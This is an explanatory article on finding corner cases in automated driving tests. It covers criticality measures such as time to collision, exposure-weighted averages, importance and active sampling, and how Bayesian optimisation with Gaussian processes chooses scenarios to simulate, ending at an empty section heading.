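# Anomaly detection and Bayesian optimisation for finding corner cases in automated driving tests

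## What is a corner case, and how is automated driving tested for it?

A corner case in automated driving is a rare situation that the driving system handles or may handle badly. For example, a car might cut in just as low sun blinds the camera, or a load might fall from a truck on a wet bend. Engineers look for corner cases in simulations and in recordings of real traffic. In simulations, they can use Bayesian optimisation, which chooses test situations one after another to find the worst outcomes in few runs. To search recordings, they can use anomaly detection, in which a model learns what normal driving looks like and flags scenes that differ from it.

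Makers of driver assistance systems have traditionally shown their products are safe by driving many kilometres on test grounds and public roads. *Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles* (Menzel, Bagschik and Maurer, 2018) argued that proving safety by distance alone is too expensive for higher levels of automation, and proposed deliberately varying the driving situations instead. Regulators have since allowed for this approach. The UN adopted the first global rules for fully autonomous vehicles on 24 June 2026 (The Straits Times, *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN*, 2026). Manufacturers must validate their systems through simulation, track tests and road trials (UN News, 2026), and their virtual test tools must meet credibility criteria.

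In a simulation, the driving software (the system under test) controls a simulated car (the ego vehicle) in simulated traffic. Testers usually treat the software as a black box, which means they set up a situation, run it and measure what happens without analysing the code. They often have little choice, because many neural networks are too large to analyse formally. Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020) note in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* that formal methods can verify properties of small networks from their weights, but that networks with millions or billions of parameters are generally too large for this.

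The tests cover the operational design domain, meaning the roads, speeds, weather and traffic for which the makers designed the system, such as motorways in dry weather. Zhang, Tao and colleagues (2021) wrote in *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* that they knew of no method that defines such a domain completely. A crash may therefore leave it unclear whether the system was weak or the situation lay outside its domain.

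### One cut-in, from words to a score

Menzel and colleagues describe test situations at three levels. A functional scenario is a sentence that experts can discuss: a slower car moves from the next lane into the space ahead of the ego vehicle. A logical scenario replaces the words with parameters, each with a range, and can add conditions, for instance that the other car must be the slower one. A concrete scenario, written x, fixes one value for every parameter, and only then can a simulator run it. Historically the concrete level came first, out of the need to specify traffic for simulators, and the logical level followed as a way to sample from it, according to *On Scenario Formalisms for Automated Driving* (2025). For the cut-in, with invented but plausible numbers, the two levels might look like this:

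| Parameter | Logical scenario | One concrete scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Gap when the other car enters the lane | 5 to 50 m | 20 m |
| Speed of the ego vehicle | 20 to 36 m/s | 30 m/s |
| Speed of the other car | 15 to 30 m/s | 20 m/s |
| Duration of the lane change | 2 to 8 s | 4 s |
| Braking by the other car afterwards | 0 to 6 m/s² | 0 m/s² |
| Road friction coefficient | 0.3 to 1.0 | 0.9 |

Suppose the system under test takes half a second to react and then brakes at 6 m/s². The tester doesn't know these values and sees only the resulting motion. The ego vehicle closes on the other car at 10 m/s, so the gap shrinks from 20 m to 15 m before braking starts. The gap shrinks by another 10² / (2 × 6) = 8.3 m during braking, which leaves the cars 6.7 m apart at their nearest. If the tester recorded only whether the cars crashed, this run would look the same as one in which the other car stayed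 far away.

A search for bad outcomes therefore needs a finer measure, the criticality score f(x). The tester computes this number from one run, and a worse outcome gives a higher score. Many such scores build on surrogate safety measures, which indicate danger even when no crash occurs. *Criticality Metrics for Automated Driving* (Westhofen, Neurohr and colleagues, 2021) traces the idea to 1968, when General Motors popularised the study of traffic conflicts as a supplement to accident counts.

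The most widely used of these measures is time to collision, which Hayward introduced in 1972 (*Scenario-Independent Criticality Assessment and Prediction for Vulnerable Road Users in Autonomous Driving*, 2026). Euro NCAP, the European car safety programme, defines it in its test protocol *Crash Avoidance Lane Departure Collisions* as the time left before the tested vehicle strikes its target if both keep their present speed. For one car behind another, it is the gap divided by the closing speed. At the moment of the cut-in, it is 20 / (30 − 20) = 2.0 s. It falls to 1.5 s during the half-second of reaction time, then dips very slightly further before rising as the brakes take effect.

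Time to collision is measured at a single instant, but f(x) has to describe a whole run. One simple option is to set f(x) to minus the lowest time to collision, which gives about −1.5 for this run and 0 for any collision. With the minimum, one bad instant scores the same as a long spell of tailgating, and a scrape scores the same as a high-speed impact. Testers could also use an average, a quantile or a sum over time, and Westhofen and colleagues hold that nobody can yet say which choice is best in general.

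The threshold for alarm is also a matter of convention. According to an archived page of the U.S. Department of Transportation, past studies classed times to collision of 0 to 0.5 s as high severity, 0.5 to 1.0 s as medium and 1.0 to 1.5 s as low. The example would just qualify as low. UN Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping, has a rule for cut-ins that limits time to collision according to the difference in speed. A further condition, in the copy on the legal database Lexploria, is that the other car's sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 s.

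Time to collision works well for cars that follow one another but poorly at junctions. Two road users' paths may cross there, but if they reach the crossing point at different times, the calculation predicts no contact and the time to collision is infinite. Post-encroachment time covers this situation by measuring the time between the first road user leaving the shared patch of road and the second one entering it. For example, suppose a cyclist at 4 m/s has 12 m to go before clearing the patch, and a car at 10 m/s is 42 m away from it. The cyclist leaves after 3.0 s and the car enters after 4.2 s, so the post-encroachment time is 1.2 s, although the time to collision was infinite throughout. Westhofen and colleagues advise combining several measures for urban intersections.

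### Exposure, failure and failure mode

None of these scores depends on how often a situation occurs. Testers describe that with the exposure probability p(x), which is how likely a concrete scenario is in real traffic. With continuous parameters, p(x) is strictly a density, and only a range of values has a probability. Corso and colleagues name expert knowledge and data as its two sources. In the scheme of Menzel and colleagues, each parameter range can have a probability distribution, and correlations can link the parameters. If drivers leave more room at higher speeds, multiplying separate distributions for gap and speed ignores that correlation and makes fast, tight cut-ins look more common than they are.

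A software update changes f(x) but not p(x), as long as other drivers behave the same around the car. Estimating a crash rate requires both, even with importance sampling, which draws informative scenarios more often than they occur and then weights the results to correct for this.

A run is a failure when its score passes a threshold that the tester has set, such as a collision or leaving the road. In the example, shortening the gap to 10 m produces a failure because the ego vehicle hits the other car at a closing speed of 6.3 m/s. At these speeds, every gap below 13.3 m ends in a crash. These crashes all have the same cause, braking too late for the gap, so they form a single failure mode no matter how many a search finds. A crash at 40 m because the camera failed to detect the other car in glare would belong to a different failure mode.

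Definitions of the score and of "failure" vary. Corso and colleagues use a cost that falls as the outcome gets worse, which only reverses the sign. "Failure" differs more, because in ISO 26262, the standard for faults in vehicle electronics, it means that an intended behaviour ends because of a fault. A driving system can crash without any faulty part if its sensors or algorithms are not good enough for the situation. A separate standard, ISO 21448, covers weaknesses of that kind, and most of the search for corner cases is for them.

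### Why nobody can run every combination

With ten values for each of its six parameters, the cut-in gives a million concrete scenarios. At one minute per run, a single computer would take 694 days. A thousand computers would take about 17 hours, but this would cover only one logical scenario, and testers would have to repeat the runs for each new version of the software.

The number of runs also grows fast. *1001 Ways of Scenario Generation for Testing of Self-driving Cars* (2023) says it depends on the number of variables, the width of their ranges and the step size. Width and step size determine how many values each parameter takes, and the number of variables is the exponent. Using twenty values per parameter instead of ten gives 64 million runs. Twelve parameters with ten values each give 10¹² runs, which would take the thousand computers about 1,900 years. Twelve is a reasonable number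 of parameters, since the table above leaves out rain, road curvature, the position of the sun and any third vehicle.

Even a completed grid can miss failures that occur between its points. If the grid tests gaps of 5, 10, 15 and so on up to 50 m, a system that loses track of the other car only between 31 and 34 m would pass every test. *Clustering-based Criticality Analysis for Testing of Automated Driving Systems* (2023) cites a demonstration by Mori and colleagues in which a grid missed scenarios more critical than any it contained. Random sampling avoids the regular spacing, but Corso and colleagues call it inefficient or even intractable when failures are rare.

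### Rare, dangerous or mishandled

Testers who can run only a small sample of the possible tests have to decide what they are looking for. The existing terms are little help because researchers use "corner case", "edge case", "critical scenario" and "anomaly" in overlapping ways, for situations that are rare in the data, dangerous in themselves or mishandled by a particular system.

Koopman and colleagues, quoted in *A Systematic Review of Edge Case Detection in Automated Driving* (Rahmani, Rieder and colleagues, 2024), define an edge case as a situation that the designers did not foresee and that seldom occurs, yet occurs often enough across a full fleet to be a problem. They accept that an edge case therefore stops being one once somebody has found and handled it. Vater and colleagues distinguish edge cases, which lie at the boundary of one parameter, from corner cases, which arise from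 a combination of values that are each normal. In this sense, a cut-in at 5 m would be an edge case, while a moderate gap, moderate braking and a damp road might together make a corner case. Rahmani and colleagues found the two terms so often interchanged that they reviewed both under one name. They count anomalies, values far from what one would expect, as only a subset of these cases.

Zhang and colleagues define a critical scenario as any scenario, common or not, with a potential risk of harm that engineers need to consider explicitly. *Navigating the Edge with the State-of-the-Art Insights into Corner Case Identification* (Shimanuki, Nascimento and colleagues, 2025), a review of 110 studies, uses "corner case" in a similar way, for the data with the highest risk, but elsewhere describes corner cases as those that the vehicle cannot handle properly. High risk and poor handling do not always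 occur together. A good system may still cope with a cut-in at 5 m, which is dangerous for any driver, while a plastic bag drifting across the road is harmless until a system brakes hard for it.

Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann (2025), in *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases*, proposed defining corner cases by the data distribution instead of by lists of examples. A new sensor reading together with its correct label is a corner case if and only if its probability under the training data is close to zero. This is the probability of an image in a dataset, not the exposure probability of a scenario in traffic. The definition covers both unfamiliar objects and changes to the whole image, such as fog. They criticised the older lists partly because a well-known taxonomy counts a traffic jam as an anomaly, although the Level 3 systems of BMW and Daimler, which drive themselves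 under limited conditions, operate only in traffic jams.

The proposal defines a corner case relative to a dataset. Fog is a corner case for a model trained only on clear days, but not once foggy images are added to the training set. This makes the term more precise, but only partly, because hardly any camera image repeats exactly, so "close to zero" depends on how one estimates the density and where one sets the threshold. The definition also does not directly account for danger. A pedestrian who steps out from behind a parked car is risky but familiar. Schmidt and colleagues largely leave such cases, where the difficulty is deciding how to behave, to future work, though they are among the most important for a tester. A definition for testing therefore has to include how the system performs as well as how rare the situation is, and it has to allow for uncertainty, because nobody knows before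 a run how the system will perform.

Corner cases come from two sources, which Rahmani and colleagues call generation and detection. In generation, testers search a simulator for concrete scenarios with a high f(x). Bayesian optimisation guides this search with a statistical model, usually a Gaussian process, that takes little compute and predicts the outcomes of runs not yet made. In detection, testers search recorded driving for scenes with a high anomaly score, which measures how far a scene departs from what a model has learned as normal. Testers might want both sources because a critical scenario can be unknown in two ways, which Zhang and colleagues distinguish. It may be an unforeseen combination of known factors, which a simulator search can find, or it may involve a factor that nobody had thought to make a parameter. For example, the first e-scooters on the road could appear in a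 recording before any engineer had included them in a logical scenario. But a recording shows only what happened on that drive, so testers have to rebuild the scene and run it to learn how a different system would have performed.

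## Why does estimating average safety need different tests from finding the worst case?

Testers should choose concrete scenarios based on what they want to know. Some want an average over all traffic, such as a crash rate or how much emergency braking lowers impact speeds. Others want to find the situations where the system does worst, so that engineers can fix the problems. Tests chosen for an accurate average can miss the worst situation. Simply averaging the results of tests that concentrate on the worst situation gives a badly distorted estimate for traffic as a whole.

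The average weights each outcome by how often its scenario occurs. It is the sum of p(x)y(x) over all scenarios, or an integral if the parameters are continuous, where p(x) describes how often scenario x occurs and y(x) is its outcome, such as the impact speed. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) recommends this kind of figure to road authorities because the public already understands risk. For each scenario, the assessor multiplies the exposure by the probability of a crash and the severity of its consequences, then adds up the products over the whole operational design domain. The worst case is the maximum of the criticality score f(x), which does not depend on exposure. A tester may also want to find the full set of failures.

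### Four regions of traffic

In this example with invented numbers, every traffic scenario a car meets falls into one of four regions, and all scenarios within a region end with the same impact speed.

| Region | Exposure p | Impact speed y (km/h) | p × y |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.988999 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.01 | 10 | 0.1 |
| C | 0.001 | 60 | 0.06 |
| D | 0.000001 | 100 | 0.0001 |

The mean impact speed is the sum of the last column, 0.1601 km/h. Region D contributes less than a thousandth of it. If a software update doubled the impact speed in D, the worst case, to 200 km/h, the mean would rise only to 0.1602 km/h. An update that raised the speed in B from 10 to 12 km/h would increase the mean by an eighth without changing the worst case. Testing D therefore barely helps to estimate the mean, and more tests in B don't help to find the worst case.

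Region D still matters because a fleet that goes through ten million traffic situations a day would have about ten crashes a day at 100 km/h.

Some researchers leave out exposure and measure how much of the scenario space is dangerous. *Towards Full-Scenario Safety Evaluation of Automated Vehicles* (2025) calls this a volume-based method and points out that a crash rate is the same volume with each scenario weighted by its probability. It also offers a proof that the two measures give approximately the same result when comparing highly automated vehicles. That cannot hold for every pair of systems. If the four regions were equally large, making B safe would remove the same volume of danger as making D safe, but it would prevent ten thousand times as many crashes.

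The reverse mistake is to treat a count of failures as a rate. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) makes this point about crashes and disengagements (occasions when the automation hands over or a human takes over) on public roads. A system that drives more miles, or in harder conditions, has more opportunities to fail, so the count means little without knowing how far and in what conditions the system drove. In simulation the problem is worse, because the tester decides how many hard scenarios to run. Ninety crashes in a hundred runs may mean that the driving system is poor or that the tester was good at choosing scenarios that cause crashes.

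### Three tasks for one simulator

Corso and colleagues divide the testing of black-box systems into three tasks. Falsification means finding any scenario in which the system fails. Most-likely failure analysis means finding the failure with the highest p(x). Failure probability estimation means computing the chance that a scenario drawn from real traffic ends in failure.

In the example, any collision counts as a failure. Finding a scenario from B, C or D would complete the falsification task. If each region contained just one scenario, the most likely failure would be the 10 km/h bump in B. The failure probability is 0.01 + 0.001 + 0.000001 = 0.011001, or about 1.1%. None of these tasks requires finding the 100 km/h crash in D, so the search for the worst case is strictly a fourth task. But it is closely related to falsification, because search programs usually look for failures by pushing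 a score towards its worst value. They can stop at the first failure or continue searching for worse ones.

The tasks also have different uses. Corso and colleagues recommend falsification for discovering unknown failure modes and finding where the system can operate safely, and failure probability estimation for acceptance and certification. *Algorithms for Validation*, a later textbook by three of the survey's authors and Sydney Katz, still lists the two as separate techniques. *Test Against High-Dimensional Uncertainties* (Arief, Cen and colleagues, 2022) similarly distinguishes falsification from "probabilistic evaluation", which aims to estimate the overall probability of meeting a failure in the real world rather than list every failure.

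The most obvious way to estimate that probability is Monte Carlo sampling, which means drawing scenarios at random according to p(x) and counting the failures. It needs no knowledge of the system, but estimating a small failure probability with a relative standard error of 10% takes roughly 100/probability runs. This comes to about 9,000 runs for the 1.1% in the example and 100 million for region D alone.

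The numbers are even larger on real roads. Arief, Cen and colleagues give a rate of 1.26 fatal cases per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that its rate was lower, a fleet would have to drive about 240 million miles without a fatal crash. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (Li, Sifakis and colleagues, 2025) cites a figure of over 11 billion miles for demonstrating safety at a 95% significance level and 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting a real difference.

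Random sampling can also miss every failure in a system that has some. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes tests of a commercial autonomous truck in a motorway cut-in, with noise distorting the truck's estimate of the other vehicle's position. Monte Carlo runs found no failures, but two methods that steer towards failures did. One was adaptive stress testing, which Corso and colleagues classify under most-likely failure analysis because it rewards probable disturbances and penalises runs that end without a failure. A thousand random tests without a failure still make a failure probability above 0.3% unlikely, but they don't show engineers what to fix.

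### Importance sampling

Importance sampling reduces the number of runs needed for an average. The tester draws scenarios from a chosen distribution, q(x), instead of p(x), and gives each result the weight p(x)/q(x). If a scenario comes up fifty times as often in the tests as in traffic, each result from it counts for one fiftieth. The estimate from N tests is

mean ≈ (1/N) × Σ [p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)] × y(xᵢ).

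Survey statisticians call the same idea inverse-probability weighting. When they sample from a finite list, they weight each sampled item by one divided by the expected number of times it would be picked. An item with a one-in-fifty chance of being picked gets a weight of 50, so it represents itself and 49 others.

The choice of q determines how much the estimate varies from one series of tests to the next. For an outcome that is never negative, the variation disappears if q is proportional to p × y. In the example, this means putting 62.46% of the tests in B, 37.48% in C and 0.06% in D. A test in B then has the weight 0.01/0.6246 = 0.01601, which multiplied by 10 km/h gives 0.1601 km/h. Tests in C and D give the same value, so a single test would be enough. Nobody can set these proportions in practice, because doing so requires knowing the impact speeds that the tests are meant to measure.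 Corso and colleagues note that the ideal q for estimating failure probability likewise depends on that probability. Practical methods therefore try to approximate the ideal q.

The table below compares 1,000 tests under this ideal with 1,000 tests drawn as they occur in traffic, and with a search that has found region D and mostly stays there. The first two columns give expected numbers.

| Region | Random, as in traffic | Best for the mean | Search for the worst case |
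|---|---|---|---|
| A | 989 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 10 | 624.6 | 50 |
| C | 1 | 374.8 | 50 |
| D | 0.001 | 0.6 | 900 |

Tests drawn as in traffic estimate the mean poorly, with a standard error of 42%, mainly because more than a third of such series never reach region C. The ideal estimator has no error, but in more than half of its series, none of the 1,000 tests falls in region D. A tester could therefore report the mean impact speed exactly and never learn that the car sometimes crashes at 100 km/h. A good estimator should rarely test in D, because D contributes so little to the mean.

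The search, by contrast, runs 900 of its 1,000 tests in the worst region, so the plain average of its results is (50 × 10 + 50 × 60 + 900 × 100)/1,000 = 93.5 km/h, 584 times the true mean.

### Why a search has no weights

Weighting could correct the figure of 93.5 km/h if a random sampler had produced the same counts by drawing B, C and D with known probabilities of 5%, 5% and 90%. The weights would be 0.2 in B, 0.02 in C and about one millionth in D, and the weighted average would again be 0.1601 km/h. Concentrating the tests on D therefore doesn't by itself prevent a correct estimate.

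Bayesian optimisation, however, normally draws nothing at random once it is under way. At each step, it ranks the candidates by an acquisition function and simulates the top one. That scenario has a selection probability of one and the others have a probability of zero, so calculating a weight for the others would mean dividing by zero. The search also doesn't supply the boundaries of each region, which a tester would need in order to multiply the region's impact speed by its exposure and add up the products. Turning the search results into a failure rate requires an additional method, such as one that adds random draws or relies on a model of the untested scenarios.

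For a weighted average to be unbiased, meaning correct on average over many repetitions, the sampler must be able to draw every scenario that contributes to the average. If it drew only B and D, each half the time, the estimate would settle at 0.1001 km/h instead of 0.1601 even after many tests, because C's contribution would always be missing. Leaving out A does no harm because A adds nothing to the average. But the tester can't know that without testing A, so it is safer to give every scenario some chance of being drawn.

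Even when a sampling method has some chance of testing an unknown failure region, that chance can be too small to help. Arief, Bai and colleagues (2021) proved this with an example in *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems*. A single parameter follows a standard bell curve, and failures occur above 4 and below −3. The tester knows only about the failures above 4, so draws tests from a bell curve centred on 4. The true failure probability is 0.00138, nearly all of it from values below −3. Ten thousand tests would almost certainly give an estimate near 0.00003, which is 44 times too low.

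The calculated standard error would be only about 2%, so the tester would have no warning. The method is still formally unbiased, because a draw below −3 would carry a weight of almost 500 million or more and pull the average up, but the chance of even one such draw in ten thousand tests is about one in 80 million. Corso and colleagues mention very large weights as a sign of a badly chosen q, but that check fails here because the draws with large weights almost never occur. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) warns that confidence in such estimates is hard to quantify when simulations are few, and notes that falsification methods also tend to cover only a limited part of the failure space. A failure region that nobody has found can therefore bias the estimated average as well as leave the search incomplete, although it matters for the average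 only if it is common enough.

### Active sampling

A tester who doesn't know a good q in advance can learn one during the tests. Imberg, Yang and colleagues (2022) developed such a method in *Active sampling* and used it to estimate the benefit of automated emergency braking, which brakes by itself when a collision is close.

The procedure starts from a complete list of scenarios whose exposure is known. The program draws a first batch from this list at random and simulates each scenario twice, once with the human driver alone and once with emergency braking. A machine learning model then uses the results to predict the outcomes of the scenarios not yet simulated, along with the likely size of its own errors. The program uses these predictions to set each scenario's probability of being drawn for the next batch. It draws and simulates that batch, weights the results by their inverse probabilities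 and pools them with the earlier ones. It repeats these steps until the standard error is small enough or the budget runs out.

In the form that the Chalmers group later used, the probability of drawing scenario x is proportional to

p(x) × √( c(x) × [ (ŷ(x) − m)² + s² ] ).

Here c(x) is the predicted chance that the driver alone would crash, ŷ(x) is the predicted benefit of the braking system, m is the current estimate of the mean benefit, and s is the typical size of the prediction error. The method therefore favours scenarios that are common, likely to produce a crash without the system, and have a benefit that is either far from the mean or hard to predict. Because distance from the mean counts equally in both directions, the method tests scenarios where the brakes work unusually well as much as those where they work unusually badly. This makes sense for estimating a mean but not for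 finding failures.

A wrong model doesn't bias the estimate, because the weights depend on the sampling probabilities used and not on whether the predictions came true. Poor predictions only make the estimate less precise. Without the error term s², though, the program would give some scenarios almost no chance of being drawn, and the occasional draw of one would carry a very large weight. In trials on 24 artificial datasets, Imberg and colleagues found that the full method never did worse than simple random sampling, even with an unsuitable model. A simplified version that treated the predictions as certain did do worse than random sampling.

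For their main experiment, Imberg and colleagues used computer reconstructions of 44 real rear-end crashes from a Volvo Cars database. They replaced the following driver's behaviour with a model that varied how long the driver looked away from the road, in 67 steps from 0 to 6.6 seconds, and how hard the driver then braked, in 15 steps. This gave 1,005 combinations for each crash and 44,220 in total. They simulated every combination with and without emergency braking, which took about 50 hours on a high-performance computer, and so knew the true averages. They could then repeat each sampling method 500 times and measure how far its estimates were from those averages.

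At 2,000 scenario pairs, the error of active sampling was 20 to 39% lower than that of importance sampling with fixed probabilities. Active sampling also needed up to 46% fewer pairs for the same accuracy. Its advantage became statistically clear after about 400 pairs for the share of crashes avoided and after about 700 for the reduction in impact speed. With 2,000 pairs, its margin of error was about 0.5 km/h for the speed reduction and one percentage point for the crashes avoided, and it used roughly 5% of the computing time needed for the full set.

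The comparison included a Gaussian process, the usual model in Bayesian optimisation. It gave good estimates of the share of crashes avoided, probably because this was close to 80% almost everywhere. It did poorly on the reduction in impact speed, which varied much more. Imberg and colleagues attribute the poor result to the difficulty of learning a separate surface for each of the 44 original crashes, whereas active sampling needs only a rough idea of where the informative scenarios are. They say a different implementation might have done better.

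The experiment shows that a Gaussian process can be a poor basis for estimating an average when the simulated outcomes are complicated and the runs are few. It is not evidence against using Bayesian optimisation to find corner cases. The program chose scenarios in proportion to the model's uncertainty, to learn the whole surface, and then calculated the average from the model's predictions. It did not search for the worst outcome, and the experiment did not measure whether it found one.

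### What domain knowledge adds, and what it assumes

The same four researchers studied the 44 crashes again in *Evaluation of adaptive sampling methods in scenario generation* (Yang, Imberg and colleagues, 2025), asking whether engineering knowledge could further reduce the number of simulations needed. They also gave each original crash equal weight, so that those the simulation reproduced easily would not dominate the result. With this weighting, emergency braking prevented 84.5% of the crashes and lowered the mean impact speed from 26.3 to 3.0 km/h, counting prevented crashes as 0 km/h.

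The engineering knowledge consists of a few rules for inferring one scenario's outcome from another's. If the driver avoids a crash after a given glance and with a given braking force, a shorter glance or harder braking will not cause one. If the driver alone avoids the crash, the driver with emergency braking will too. If emergency braking prevents a crash, it will also prevent one in milder versions of the scenario. If a long glance leads to the highest possible impact speed, a longer one will lead to the same speed. After each batch, the program removes the scenarios whose outcomes it can now infer.

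These rules reduced the error of active sampling by 32 to 89% at 6,000 simulations, depending on the outcome measured. Drawing a separate sample for each of the 44 crashes (stratification) also helped. With either improvement, ordinary importance sampling did about as well as active sampling. Yang and colleagues suggest that the benefits overlap, because the rules and the machine learning model both steer the tests away from scenarios in which nothing happens. Larger batches suit parallel computers, but they mean the model is updated less often. Going from 44 to 132 simulations per batch reduced accuracy only slightly, while going to 440 reduced it noticeably more.

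The rules are risky for a tester looking for corner cases because they assume that a system which copes with a hard scenario will also cope with an easier one. Li and colleagues call this property rationality and found that most of the eight open-source autopilots they tested lacked it or a related kind of consistency. A full autopilot chooses between manoeuvres and can choose badly in an easy situation, so its behaviour may be less consistent than that of an emergency brake. In the Volvo simulations, the rules evidently held well enough to give an accurate average, since Yang and colleagues checked the estimates against the complete results. But an isolated failure among easy scenarios would hardly change that average, and a program that infers the outcomes of those scenarios would never run the test that reveals the failure. The rule that emergency braking cannot cause a crash also excludes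 cases where a car brakes for no reason and is hit from behind.

Crashes are also common in this benchmark, which makes it an unusual test of finding rare events. Without emergency braking, 38.5% of the simulations ended in a crash, because all of them started from a real crash and in many the driver was looking away. The two studies therefore show how to estimate a benefit efficiently when informative scenarios are plentiful. Neither measured how many distinct failures of the braking system a method found, or how soon it found the worst one.

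Yang and colleagues acknowledge this among their limitations. They write that their methods may be less effective for identifying corner cases or extreme scenarios, and that methods designed for anomaly detection or Bayesian optimisation may be better suited to that purpose. The study did not test this, as its comparison included no anomaly detector or Bayesian optimiser. The two works cited in support are a general survey of anomaly detection from 2009 and a general tutorial on Bayesian optimisation from 2018. The four-region example gives some reason to expect that they are right, at least for a search of the simulator, because the best method for estimating the mean runs, on average, fewer than one test in a thousand in the worst region. But the example doesn't show that a search would find that region, because it assumes the 900 tests in region D, and a real search starts without knowing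 that D exists.

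## How does Bayesian optimisation choose the next scenario to simulate?

Before each run, Bayesian optimisation ranks the untested scenarios by an acquisition function. This function uses a statistical model that predicts each scenario's criticality score f(x) and the uncertainty of that prediction. The method updates the model after every run. *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization* (Frazier, 2018) describes the method as suited to continuous functions that are slow or costly to evaluate, with a budget of a few hundred evaluations and usually no more than 20 parameters. A tester who can simulate only 300 of the million concrete cut-ins faces this kind of problem.

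### The loop

The model needs some data before it can make useful predictions, so the search starts with seed runs spread over the whole parameter space. Awasthi, Imran and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Optimization applied for accelerated Virtual Validation of the Autonomous Driving Function*, give a rule of thumb of two to five seed runs per parameter, or 12 to 30 for the six-parameter cut-in. They choose the seeds by Latin hypercube sampling, which divides each parameter's range into as many intervals as there are runs and places one run in each interval. With 20 seed runs, for example, each interval in the 5 to 50 m range of gaps is 2.25 m wide.

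The program then fits the model to the seed results and uses it, without running the simulator, to look for the scenario with the highest acquisition value. According to *BO-Arena* (Doumont, Christie and colleagues, 2026), a program usually calculates the acquisition function for a large set of candidates, keeps the best few and adjusts their parameters in small steps until the value stops rising. The simulator runs the best scenario found, the program adds the new score to its data and refits the model, and the cycle repeats.

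Most searches stop when the budget runs out. Awasthi and colleagues also stopped once the search had found at least one scenario in every group of failures known from an earlier, exhaustive set of simulations. That rule works for measuring a method's speed, but not for testing a new system whose failures are unknown. Zhu, Bemporad and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Critical Scenarios in Feedback Control Systems for Automated Driving*, warn that failing to find a critical scenario doesn't guarantee that none exists.

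### The Gaussian process

The usual model is a Gaussian process, which assumes that similar scenarios tend to have similar scores. A formula called the kernel defines how similar. The squared-exponential kernel, one of the most common, is

k(x, x′) = s² × exp( −½ × Σ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)² / ℓᵢ² ).

Here x and x′ are two scenarios, and xᵢ is the value of the i-th parameter, such as the gap. The prior standard deviation s is how much scores are assumed to vary before any runs. The length scale ℓᵢ sets how far the parameter must change before the score changes noticeably. If the length scale for the gap is 10 m, the scores of two cut-ins that differ only in the gap have a correlation of 0.88 when the gaps differ by 5 m and 0.01 when they differ by 30 m.

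After n runs, the model's prediction for an untested scenario x is a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ²:

μ(x) = m + k(x)ᵀ K⁻¹ r

σ²(x) = s² − k(x)ᵀ K⁻¹ k(x)

The constant m is the score the model predicts without any data. The list r contains the difference between each run's score and m, and k(x) contains the kernel values between x and each tested scenario. K is the n-by-n table of kernel values among the tested scenarios. Multiplying by its inverse, K⁻¹, prevents the model from counting nearly identical runs as separate evidence. The superscript T turns a column of numbers into a row, so that each product is a single number.

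With only one run, the formulas can be worked by hand. The cut-in at 20 m had a score of about −1.5, which is minus its lowest time to collision. Suppose m is −2.5, s is 1 and the length scale is 10 m. The run's score is then 1 above m. At 25 m, the correlation is 0.88, so the predicted score is −2.5 + 0.88 × 1 = −1.62, with a standard deviation of √(1 − 0.88²) = 0.47. The true score at 25 m is −2.0, which is within one standard deviation of the prediction. At 50 m, the prediction is −2.49 with a standard deviation of 1.00, almost the same as before the run.

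The scores in r appear in the formula for the mean but not in the one for the variance. An unexpected crash therefore reduces the uncertainty around it just as much as an uneventful run would, unless the program also changes s or the length scales. Betti, Chatzi and Tiso (2026), in *Efficient regime boundary detection in discontinuous simulation models*, describe how this helps when several computers run simulations at once. After picking a scenario, the program reduces the uncertainty around it as if the run had finished, then picks the next one, so the batch doesn't cluster in one place.

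The program usually sets s and the length scales by maximum likelihood, choosing the values that make the observed scores most probable. Frazier notes that this sometimes gives unreasonable values, such as ones that make the function vary far too quickly. A prior distribution on the length scales can prevent this. Exact fitting also becomes slow with many runs because the computation grows with the cube of their number, though this hardly matters for 300 runs. For about 20,000 runs, Doumont and colleagues fitted the model to only the latest 100 results and still matched a much more complicated method on their test problems.

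### Four acquisition functions

An acquisition function has to balance two reasons for running a scenario. The model may predict a high score, or its prediction may be so uncertain that the actual score could be high. The four most familiar acquisition functions balance these reasons differently.

Probability of improvement is the chance that a candidate will score higher than f*, the highest score so far. In a search for failures, a higher score means a worse outcome. The probability equals Φ(z), the area under the standard normal curve to the left of z, where z = (μ − f*)/σ.

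Expected improvement is the average amount by which the candidate will exceed f*, counting zero if it falls short. Its formula is (μ − f*) × Φ(z) + σ × φ(z), where φ is the height of the standard bell curve.

The upper confidence bound is simply μ + βσ, an optimistic guess at the score, with β chosen by the tester.

Thompson sampling draws one possible score surface at random from the Gaussian process and simulates the scenario where that surface is highest.

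Suppose the best score so far is 2.1. Candidate A has a predicted score of 2.0 with a standard deviation of 0.2, and candidate B has a predicted score of 1.2 with a standard deviation of 1.0. A's score is probably close to the best, while B's is probably worse but much less certain.

| Rule | Candidate A | Candidate B | Next run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of improvement | 0.31 | 0.18 | A |
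| Expected improvement | 0.04 | 0.10 | B |
| Upper confidence bound, β = 2 | 2.4 | 3.2 | B |
| Thompson sampling, chance of being chosen | 78% | 22% | Usually A |

The last row treats the two scores as independent. A is more likely than B to beat 2.1, but its average gain when it does is only 0.13, compared with 0.55 for B. Probability of improvement ignores the size of the gain, so it tends to keep the search close to the best scenario already found. Awasthi and colleagues add a margin, so their version measures the probability that a candidate beats the best score by at least a set amount. In this example, any margin above 0.1 would put B first. The upper confidence bound also depends on its setting, and would rank A first if β were below 1.

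Frazier calls expected improvement the most commonly used rule. It is the best choice if only one run remains and the tester will report the worst scenario that was actually simulated. With more runs left, a less promising scenario might be worth simulating for what it reveals about others, but computing the best plan several runs ahead is extremely hard. In the few special cases where researchers could compute it, simple one-step rules did almost as well.

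### Designing the criticality score

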